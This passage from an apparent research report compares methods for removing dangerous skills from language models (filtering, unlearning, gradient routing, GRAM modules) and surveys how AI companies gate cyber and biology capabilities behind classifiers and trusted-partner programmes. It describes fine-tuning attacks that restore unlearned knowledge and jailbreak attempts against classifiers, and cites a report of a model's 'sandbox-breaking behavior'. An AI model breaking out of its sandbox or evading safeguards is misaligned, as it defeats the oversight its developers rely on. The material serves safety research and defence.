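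If the restricted domains are small, training the whole family takes about as much compute as training one ordinary model. The developer still has to run a full-size model for each version, which is wasteful if only a few laboratories use the virology version.

LoRA adapters reduce this second cost. The developer trains one of these small add-ons for each domain and attaches it only when an approved user sends a request. Many adapters can share one copy of the base model. But an adapter may be too small to hold a skill that takes a lot of training to learn. A partner who needs two skills may also need two adapters at once, and adapters do not always work well together.

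Separately trained parts can work well together if the developer designs the model to combine them. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model in which different organisations train their own expert modules on private data, and a user can include or exclude each module without further training. Combining a general module with these specialist modules improved performance by 41% on average. The purpose was to respect data owners' wishes and licences, so the result provides little evidence about whether an attacker could restore an excluded skill.

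### Unlearning without a new student

Unlearning starts from the finished central model, so the developer does not have to decide in advance which skills to restrict. Each version needs only a short extra training run. If that run were enough to remove the restricted skills, the developer would have little reason to use distillation.

But the evidence against unlearning on its own keeps growing. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on biological weapons knowledge and found that none could prevent relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that had unlearned biology and cyber knowledge through RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general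 abilities, so a relearning test needs to check that the model still works. The results in *Distance Is Not Enough* suggest that the methods differ mainly in how quickly the knowledge returns, since it eventually returned with all of them.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that fine-tuning could defeat every method it tested, including its own, K-FADE. However, K-FADE produces a fixed change to the weights, so a developer that keeps the weights can reapply it with little compute after a customer fine-tunes the model through the developer's service. This does nothing against someone who has a copy of the weights.

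### Training a skill into one part of the model

Gradient routing tries to put a skill in known weights during training, so that the developer can remove it more easily. After a model reads a batch of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each weight. Normally every weight can change, but with gradient routing, restricted text changes mainly the weights set aside for it. The developer can later switch those weights off.

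This also helps with mistakes in the labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology classifier used by O'Brien's team caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A looser filter would keep more harmless documents but also let through more dangerous ones, which the model could then learn from.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with some of its weights set aside for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only those weights. Articles that were clearly about something else trained the rest of the model with the biology weights switched off, and articles whose topic was uncertain could change all the weights. After training, the researchers set the biology weights to zero.

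This method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of general knowledge. It took about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 to 92 million for filtered models and 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU.

### How GRAM works

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published in July 2026 by Ethan Roland and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic, extends this idea to several restricted domains at once. Its method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM.

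Most language models are transformers, which consist of many similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. GRAM keeps a large core MLP in every layer and adds a small module beside it for each restricted domain. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

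h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ × Eᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the input to the MLP part of the layer, h_out is the output, and Eᵢ is the core MLP or one of the modules. The switch mᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ is on and 0 if it is off. The core's switch is always 1.

The main experiment used a model with about 800 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four restricted domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code, such as a company's private codebase. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP.

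The label on each batch determines which parts of the model run and which are updated. "Core" here includes everything the versions share, such as the attention weights.

| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text, 80% of the time | Core | Core |
| General text, 20% of the time | Core and one random module | Both |
| Virology text, half the time | Core and virology module | Both |
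| Virology text, the other half | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

The second row trains the core to work with a module switched on. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, leaving it out made the core noticeably worse on general text whenever a module was active. When a random module was always on, the core came to depend on the modules and did badly without them.

The third row lets the core learn from virology papers as a compromise between separation and performance. In the stories experiment, completely blocking this kind of learning gave the strongest separation but weakened both general performance and the restricted skills. Always allowing it improved the model on everything, including the topics it was supposed to lack when their modules were off.

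After training, the developer turns modules on or off for each user. Users of the public version cannot turn a module back on through prompts, because the server controls the switches. The developer can also turn a module partly on by setting its switch between 0 and 1. As Roland and colleagues turned up one module, the matching skill improved gradually, while general performance stayed about the same.

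### Four modules and sixteen profiles

Each of the four modules can be on or off, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible capability profiles. In general, there are 2^(N−1) profiles, where N is the number of restricted domains plus one for the core.

The researchers mainly tested five of these profiles, which were the core alone and the core with each module in turn. Filtering took five training runs to produce these models and GRAM took one, so GRAM used a fifth of the training compute. The reduction would be larger with all sixteen profiles. For a developer that wants only a public version and one restricted version, GRAM would cut training compute by about half.

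The other profiles require modules to work together. Roland and colleagues found that a model performed about as well on virology with all four modules on as with only its virology module on, even though it had never trained with all four on. LoRA adapters generally got worse when the researchers combined them. In another test, on stories, GRAM still separated the topics when the number of modules rose from 4 to 20, although somewhat less cleanly.

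### What a compute ratio measures

Most of GRAM's results are compute ratios. The idea is to ask how much training an ordinary model would need to predict a kind of text equally well. The researchers train a baseline model on all the data, record its loss on virology text (for example) as training goes on, and fit a curve L(s) that gives the loss after s steps. Running the curve backwards, written L⁻¹, turns a loss into a number of steps. The compute ratio of a model M on a dataset D is then:

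CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(loss of M on D) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline on D)

The curve has the form L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where A, s₀ and α are fitted to the baseline's results. Suppose A is 8, s₀ is 0 and α is 0.1, and the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. Its loss on virology text ends at about 2.97. A public version with a loss of 3.13 would match the baseline at about 12,000 steps, so its compute ratio would be 12,000 / 20,000, or 0.60.

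In this invented example, the model with a ratio of 0.60 has a virology loss only about 5% higher than the baseline's, but the baseline needed the last 40% of its training to close that gap. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that the model has 60% of the baseline's virology skill. A developer wants ratios near 1 on general text and permitted skills, and low ratios on removed skills.

Even a model that has never seen a restricted dataset can get a fairly high ratio, because much of what it learns elsewhere still helps. The stories experiment shows this clearly. These are the average ratios for small models, most with about 26 million parameters, with separate columns for the removed topics before and after a short fine-tuning attack:

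| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, presumably because a story about aliens has a lot in common with other stories. GRAM's scores were close to those of filtering in every column. Branching and adapters scored lower on removed topics, but they were also worse at general text, so better removal doesn't explain all of the difference. After the attack, the unlearned models had almost returned to the baseline score.

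### What happened in the realistic tests

The results were similar for the 800-million-parameter models. GRAM, branching and adapters all nearly matched filtering, and a short attack reversed most of the unlearning. With its module on, GRAM reached about 0.98 on virology, while the adapter reached 0.95.

GRAM had a clear advantage in a test with 400-million-parameter models where the researchers hid the labels on half of the data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, so their core models learned from restricted papers. GRAM trained the core and every module together on the unlabelled text. With all modules off, it scored 0.60 on the restricted domains, where lower is better, compared with 0.85 for each of the other methods. It scored slightly lower than they did on general text, at 0.96 versus 0.99.

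Roland and colleagues think this happened because of absorption, in which a module that has begun to specialise in virology also picks up most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. They have not confirmed this explanation. Real labelling errors may also be harder to handle than randomly missing labels, since a classifier tends to miss the unusual or ambiguous documents. But gradient routing still did better than filtering in the Wikipedia experiment, where Shilov and colleagues used a real classifier.

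The researchers also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With filtering and GRAM, larger models fell further behind the baseline on removed domains but stayed close to it on general text. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was more effective in larger models. This may be because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models gain more from specialist documents.

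At 5 billion parameters, GRAM with the virology module on did better on virology than the trend would predict. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in the training procedure. In the smaller GRAM models, some of the learning signal from general text had leaked into the modules and weakened them, so the researchers compensated with extra restricted text. They fixed the leak at 5 billion but kept the extra text. A test at 200 million parameters supports this explanation, but they did not repeat the largest run, and a dotted line on their graph marks their guess at the correct value. The error affects how well GRAM keeps a skill, but probably not how well it removes one.

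### How far to trust the GRAM results

The fine-tuning attack was small, using about half a million tokens from each removed domain at every model size, although the model could be trained on them up to 200 times. O'Brien's team used roughly 300 times as much distinct text. Larger models were trained on more data, so the attack text shrank relative to each domain's training text, from about a fifth at 50 million parameters to only about 0.2% at 5 billion. This must account for some of the apparent gain in robustness with size. Roland and colleagues say that an attacker with much more data or compute should expect partial recovery.

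The removal was also incomplete because the researchers labelled data by source. A virology paper was restricted, but a web page about viruses counted as general text. Rathi and Radford looked for medical tokens in every document, which probably helps explain why their filter had a much larger effect. If the filter was loose, GRAM can closely approximate a filtered model and still retain a good deal of information about viruses.

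Nobody has yet shown that GRAM's separation survives instruction training or reinforcement learning, which come later and could spread a restricted skill into the core. The evidence for filtering is a little better, because Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to chat and the models still lacked the medical knowledge. The largest GRAM model is far smaller than leading commercial ones. Roland and colleagues also admit that developers may not want the extra complexity.

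### Skills that are hard to separate

All of these methods require someone to decide what belongs to the restricted skill. This is difficult when the skill depends on much of the same knowledge as useful skills. Even in the medical experiment, token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, although it did not affect less related subjects.

Cybersecurity is probably harder. In the GRAM experiment, the restricted domain included papers on cryptography, networking and operating systems, and switching off the module would remove that knowledge for everyone. A public version trained this way might be safer because it was bad at security in general, so the hospital's security team, like the criminal, would lose help with everyday defence as well as exploits.

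A narrower module could hold only exploits and detailed attack techniques, but a capable model might work those out from the programming knowledge left in the core. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved both whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive security and whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data. GPT-2 is a mild precedent because it picked up some basic French from scraps of the language in English documents, as Rathi and Radford recall.

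Knowledge of biological weapons may therefore be better suited to removal than knowledge of exploit writing. A developer can leave out papers on how to make a virus more transmissible and still have a good general assistant, which it couldn't do if it left out programming.

### How these methods compare with distillation

If a developer knows which skills it wants to restrict before it trains its central model, GRAM or adapters seem to take less compute than training a new distilled student for each version. Distillation is more useful when the central model already exists, or when the developer finds out about a dangerous skill only after training. Distillation's best results come from smaller models than those in the main filtering experiments. UNDO, a variant that uses less compute by damaging and repairing an existing model, had mixed results on realistic data.

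| Method | Training for five versions | Models to run | Does removal survive fine-tuning? | When the developer must choose the skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Five full runs | Five | Best evidence; resisted up to 10,000 steps at 6.9 billion parameters | Before training |
| Branching | About one run in total | Five | About as well as filtering in small attacks | Before training the base |
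| LoRA adapters | About one run in total | One, plus adapters | About as well as filtering in small attacks, up to 5 billion parameters | Before training the base |
| Unlearning alone | One run, plus a short one per version | Five | No | After training |
| GRAM | One run | One, with modules | About as well as filtering in small attacks, up to 5 billion parameters | Before training |
| Unlearning, then distillation | One central run, plus a student for each reduced version | Five | Nearly as well as filtering in the best small experiments | After training |

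## How do AI companies separate public and restricted models today?

AI companies mostly separate public and restricted models with safeguards. Some put different safeguards around a single model, and some train a copy to refuse less and give it to approved users. As of the end of November 2026, no company appears to have documented making a public version by distilling its central model and leaving out a dual-use capability. Companies publish little about how they train their models, so one may have done this without saying so.

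| What the company changes | Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards around one model | Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Safeguards around one model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access |
| Further training for approved work | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Training for approved work | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
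| More permissive safeguards, and probably further training | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| Training meant to weaken a skill | Claude Opus 4.7 | None of its own; Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's restricted model at the time |

### One model behind two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos, and set the same price for both.

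Suppose the hospital's security team asks Fable for an exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a later public model with almost the same cyber safeguards, explains how the blocking works. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations. If it flags the conversation, a second model, trained as a classifier, also checks it, and the two results together determine whether the request is blocked. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers blocked requests in Fable's place, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. If Anthropic approves the hospital for Mythos, the team can send the same request to the same model and get the exploit.

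The switch to Opus 4.8 is itself a safeguard, because that model is much worse at writing exploits. A criminal who talked it into helping would still get much less than a partner gets from Mythos 5. Anthropic tested both models on known crashes in the Firefox browser, with the safeguards turned off. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 22.

At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on Anthropic's cyber tests, although nobody in those tests tried to get around them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of blocked requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief first trial.

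The public model, Fable, still has cyber capabilities, though some press coverage obscured this. Bloomberg headlined its report *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but the article describes a model with guardrails that block certain requests. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* more accurately describes a layer of settings, separate from the model's weights, that Anthropic applies when the model runs. In the notation of Shah and colleagues, Fable is Model[with-X] behind a permission check.

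This arrangement also provides the clearest example of a restricted biology model. Fable's classifiers initially sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned to lift those safeguards for selected biomedical researchers but keep the cyber safeguards. For its security partners, it planned to lift the cyber safeguards but keep the biology and chemistry ones. One set of weights could then serve at least three capability profiles. GRAM's modules do something similar, but here the classifiers do the switching and the skills stay in the model.

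Anthropic said it blocked so much biology because it was concerned that well-resourced attackers would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. As an example, it described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into cells in gene therapy. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic's Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for this task. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same ability. The system card for the pair says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though Anthropic judged that the model fell below its threshold for novel weapons.

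The pattern has continued through two updates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls the September versions "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company saying the same about the November versions. At the end of November, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector through a government version of Amazon's cloud.

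The safeguards have changed more than the arrangement. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are just as robust. Blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, but blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have kept the older model for cyber requests because Opus 5 is far better at writing exploits and produced 131 working ones in the Firefox test.

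Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme for security work, by running it inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. Anthropic controls what these customers can do with the model instead of vetting them and giving them direct access.

### Variants trained to refuse less

OpenAI's partners can get a model with different weights. OpenAI released the security model GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber a month later, and GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. It made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training the general model GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less and to do certain security tasks better.

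Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for approved security workers. Its Blue tier gives them the general model without the safeguards outside it, and its Red tier gives them access to specially trained models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares four arrangements and reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported this figure.

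| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI calls this measure the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It shows how often a model responds to requests about chaining exploits, bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a machine and similar tasks. It measures willingness, so an answer can count as completed even if the exploit would not work. OpenAI designed the test to show how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses, and does not say how many requests the test contains. The 1.5% means that GPT-5.6 Sol declines nearly all of these advanced requests, but not that it declines nearly all security work.

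In one example, the user asked for a macOS program that gets around password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. A tester might need this to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could use it to take over people's accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, although OpenAI had trained it to be permissive.

Removing the outer safeguards raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the refusals on this test came from the model's own training. However, OpenAI's test used direct requests, and the outer safeguards might catch jailbreaks that the model's training doesn't stop. The result helps explain why OpenAI makes separate variants. Anthropic seems to rely more on classifiers outside the model, since it can turn Fable into Mythos by lifting safeguards.

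The two OpenAI models differ much less in skill than in willingness. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributes to the model sometimes writing shorter reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, when each model had the standard 300 turns, but the gap narrowed with 600 turns.

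GPT-5.6 Sol can write difficult exploits but declines to do so for most people. OpenAI added some skill to the restricted version, but the public version already had a great deal, and only its refusals and safeguards keep ordinary users from using that skill.

GPT-6 Astra, the general model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests in its public version. In November the company introduced *GPT-6 Cyber*, a separate model for security research. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on a test called RemoteExploitBench, where GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra refused all of them, even with Daybreak Blue access.

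Unlike the 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, this 95% reflects success as well as willingness. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, because it could not get an exploit to work remotely. If one failure amounts to 5%, the test had only about twenty tasks. Astra's zero reflects its refusals, so it doesn't show whether Astra could have done the work. On a different test, which asked models to find weaknesses in websites, Astra scored 32% and GPT-6 Cyber 40.3%.

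GPT-6 Cyber seems to be a real advance on earlier security models. It wrote working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same testing system, and OpenAI classified its cyber capability as Critical, a level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. But GPT-6 Cyber is from a newer generation than GPT-5.6 Sol and also had special training, so comparing the two doesn't show how much OpenAI gained by making a separate variant.

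Google's Cyber model is harder to classify, but it is probably a specially trained variant of Flash. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that the Cyber version has more permissive safeguards for cybersecurity and that only trusted defenders can use it, which could also describe one model with two sets of safeguards. However, Google DeepMind (2026) said that the previous version, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, was built on top of Flash and was better than the ordinary Flash models at finding and patching vulnerabilities.

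Google DeepMind presented 3.5 Flash Cyber, part of Google's Flash line of faster, cheaper models, as an alternative to large, expensive security models. Google therefore specialised a fairly small model for its partners, whereas the proposed arrangement would give partners the full skills of the central model. Part of the capability may also come from the surrounding software. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes supplying the model to partners with CodeMender, a system that finds, verifies and fixes vulnerabilities.

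### Weakening a skill during training

Anthropic has tried at least once to reduce a model's cyber capabilities during training. In its April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, reproduced in the forum post *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training the model, meaning that it tried to lower cyber skills relative to other skills.

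The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* calls this deliberate throttling, which suggests a more definite result than the announcement does. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how it tried to reduce the skills, and it doesn't seem to have published a measurement of how far they fell. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concluded from the system card that the model was about as good at cyber tasks as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but more capable overall.

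A modest reduction could produce that pattern if training held back the model's cyber skills while its other skills improved. The upgrade might also have done little for security work even without the reduction. Distinguishing these explanations would require the same model trained without the attempted reduction, plus a relearning test. In addition to attempting the reduction, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests.

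Three months later Anthropic reported a milder approach with Opus 5. It had not deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks, and thought that whatever cyber skill the model had probably came from general improvement. That skill was considerable. These are some of Anthropic's results with the safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
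| Full exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Full exploits in 250 Firefox attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented the model's weaker exploit writing as a deliberate outcome. The system card supports the narrower claim that Anthropic didn't aim for cyber skill and the model gained a good deal of it anyway. Anthropic also considers Mythos 5 more capable overall, so the remaining gap could come from general ability as much as from the choice of training tasks.

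AISI judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, poorly defended company networks. It tested the model in simulated networks with weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. In one simulation, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. Anthropic's tests mostly measure whether a model can build a new exploit, which an attacker doesn't always need. A public version that is worse at writing exploits could still be as useful as the restricted version to a criminal who has already got into a hospital's network.

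Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable, which suggests that leaving security tasks out of the training was not enough on its own.

### Distilling for price

AI companies routinely distill their models into smaller ones that are cheaper and faster to run. The smaller models tend to be somewhat worse at most things, including writing exploits. But the companies aren't trying to remove that skill in particular, and a good small model may keep more of it than a developer would want to give the public.

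Companies commonly sell models in several sizes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduces Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. These descriptions concern price and speed, and do not show whether OpenAI used distillation to make Terra and Luna. Even if it did, they would be general models of different strengths, and a hospital could not assume that Luna had no dangerous skills.

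The proposed arrangement would add unlearning before distillation, as Lee and colleagues suggested, and a relearning test after it. No company appears to have reported making a released model this way.

Opus 5's training partly resembles distilling a public version without the skill of writing exploits. Anthropic says that the training data included material generated by other models, which is distillation in a loose sense, and that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks. But Anthropic does not name the other models or describe removing exploits from their outputs. Opus 5 also wrote six times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8 in the Firefox test, so it is a poor example of a public version that lacks this skill.

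### Why companies prefer safeguards

Speed is the reason Anthropic has stated most openly. It wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, and accepted safeguards that would block some harmless requests. Filtering the pretraining data would have required training another model from scratch. A classifier can go in front of a finished model, and the company can extend it when testers find a new way around it.

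Cost probably matters too, although the companies say less about it. Because Anthropic uses one model for both products, it trains only once, and much of its testing applies to both. It assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, and said that Fable's results would be similar because the underlying model was the same. OpenAI had to evaluate GPT-5.6-Cyber separately before releasing it, because further training could have changed its abilities. A public version with a skill removed would also need its own tests, partly to check whether the removal had damaged anything else.

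Safeguards are easier to reverse because the developer can change the classifier without retraining the model when customers complain about blocks. Anthropic did this with Opus 5 when it allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities but kept blocking searches of compiled programs, which it considers more common in attacks. The two tasks draw on much of the same knowledge, so it would be very hard to block only one by removing part of the model's ability. A classifier can distinguish them by the material the user supplies.

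A developer can also lift a safeguard for one approved customer and restore it later. If the developer had instead removed the skill from the public version, it would have to run a second model for that customer.

The biggest obstacle to removing dangerous capabilities may be that cyber skill is entangled with programming. Firefox exploits rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5 without deliberate security training, and coding was among Opus 5's largest gains. Companies compete heavily on coding, so removing cyber skill would weaken the public version at what many customers pay for. Biology is probably easier to separate, and a public model without detailed virology might sell nearly as well, but Anthropic has used classifiers for biology too.

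All of these advantages depend on the developer hosting the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals, so a company that wants to publish its weights has a much stronger reason to try to remove the skill.

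## How do trusted-partner programmes admit and supervise users?

Anthropic and OpenAI check an applicant's identity, ask for evidence of legitimate security work, assign an access tier and monitor how the partner uses the model. Both companies publish detailed entry requirements for their cybersecurity programmes but much less about supervision. On their main programme pages, neither company sets a regular date for renewing an approval or reports how much misuse its monitoring catches.

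### The programmes and their tiers

In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI promised a trusted-access programme but had not yet decided which capabilities to offer widely and which to restrict. It opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, letting individuals verify their identity automatically and giving a few organisations more permissive models. In April it added higher tiers, and TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* described an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August.

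In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview and later Mythos 5 to a much smaller group of organisations that secure critical software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted these defenders to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. In August, Anthropic and the US government were still expanding Glasswing to organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

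The wider route is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which used to offer a single level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Moving up a tier therefore changes what Anthropic lets the model do, but not the model itself. OpenAI's tiers differ in both the model and what it is allowed to do.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | What the partner gets |
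|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Fewer blocks on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | Fewer blocks than Defense Access |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Help with work that Red Team Access still blocks |
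| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Fewer refusals from some general models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | Fewer refusals from general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Blue approval reduces refusals on only some models. At the end of November, OpenAI reduced refusals for Blue users on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra and the 6.1 and 6.2 models kept their ordinary safeguards, although Blue users inside an organisation with Red approval could get fewer refusals from Astra and the 6.1 models. Most Blue partners therefore have to choose between OpenAI's newest general models and a model that refuses less.

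OpenAI and Anthropic say little about how many people they have admitted. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, without a breakdown by tier. Anthropic's page for its verification programme gives no figure. Neither company's programme pages show how many applicants it has rejected.

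### The hospital applies

Suppose the hospital with the flawed patient records software applies to Anthropic because it wants an exploit to test its workaround. An owner or administrator of the hospital's account must submit the application, and the hospital can submit only one. Anthropic asks for the hospital's legal name, address and business registration number. The person applying needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Banks call this kind of identity check know-your-customer, or KYC.

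OpenAI's process for organisations is similar. According to the terms OpenAI had published by August, applicants describe their organisation and its planned use, then go through an ID check and a check of basic company information.

OpenAI adds stricter account security for individuals. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that these users go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer (KYC) check. They must also be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that holds a login secret that can't be copied. OpenAI turns off password sign-in for these accounts, so a stolen password can't be used to get in. But researchers who lose all their keys may permanently lose their accounts.

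Identity checks establish that the hospital exists, but Anthropic also wants to know whether the hospital does the work it describes. The evidence Anthropic asks for depends on the access tier. Defense Access covers checking vulnerabilities and would only require the hospital to describe its security work and attest to some basic login controls. But the hospital wants a working exploit, and exploit development falls under Red Team Access.

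For that tier, an in-house team has to supply all of the following:

- Proof that the hospital has a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid scheme for rewarding people who report flaws that has run for at least a year.
- The name of the testing team, its leader and its approximate size.
- Confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
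- Evidence of skill, which can be professional certifications, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test.

A hospital applying as an operator of critical infrastructure must also be listed in a sector registry, but it can cite a legal security obligation in its sector as proof of its security programme. It must attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its team uses and restricts outgoing network connections.

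Anthropic can verify some of this independently. It prefers links to public registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. Its software also blocks access until certain account settings meet the requirements. But Anthropic doesn't describe any inspection of the background checks or of the approval for each test, so it seems to rely on the hospital's own statements about those.

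Many hospitals have no in-house team to test their systems by attacking them. Anthropic says the outside firm they hire should apply instead. The firm then needs a second approval to work for clients, usually as a managed service, in which its staff use the model and give the hospital only finished results they have reviewed. The hospital would get its workaround tested without sending the model a prompt.

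Timing could be the bigger obstacle. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand was delaying Red Team decisions in early December. Approval for a managed service takes about another week. OpenAI gives no target time. In practice, a hospital has to join before it has an emergency. If it applies the day after it discovers the flaw, it will probably have to manage without the exploit, although Anthropic would give it Defense Access in the meantime if it qualified.

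### What a partner agrees to

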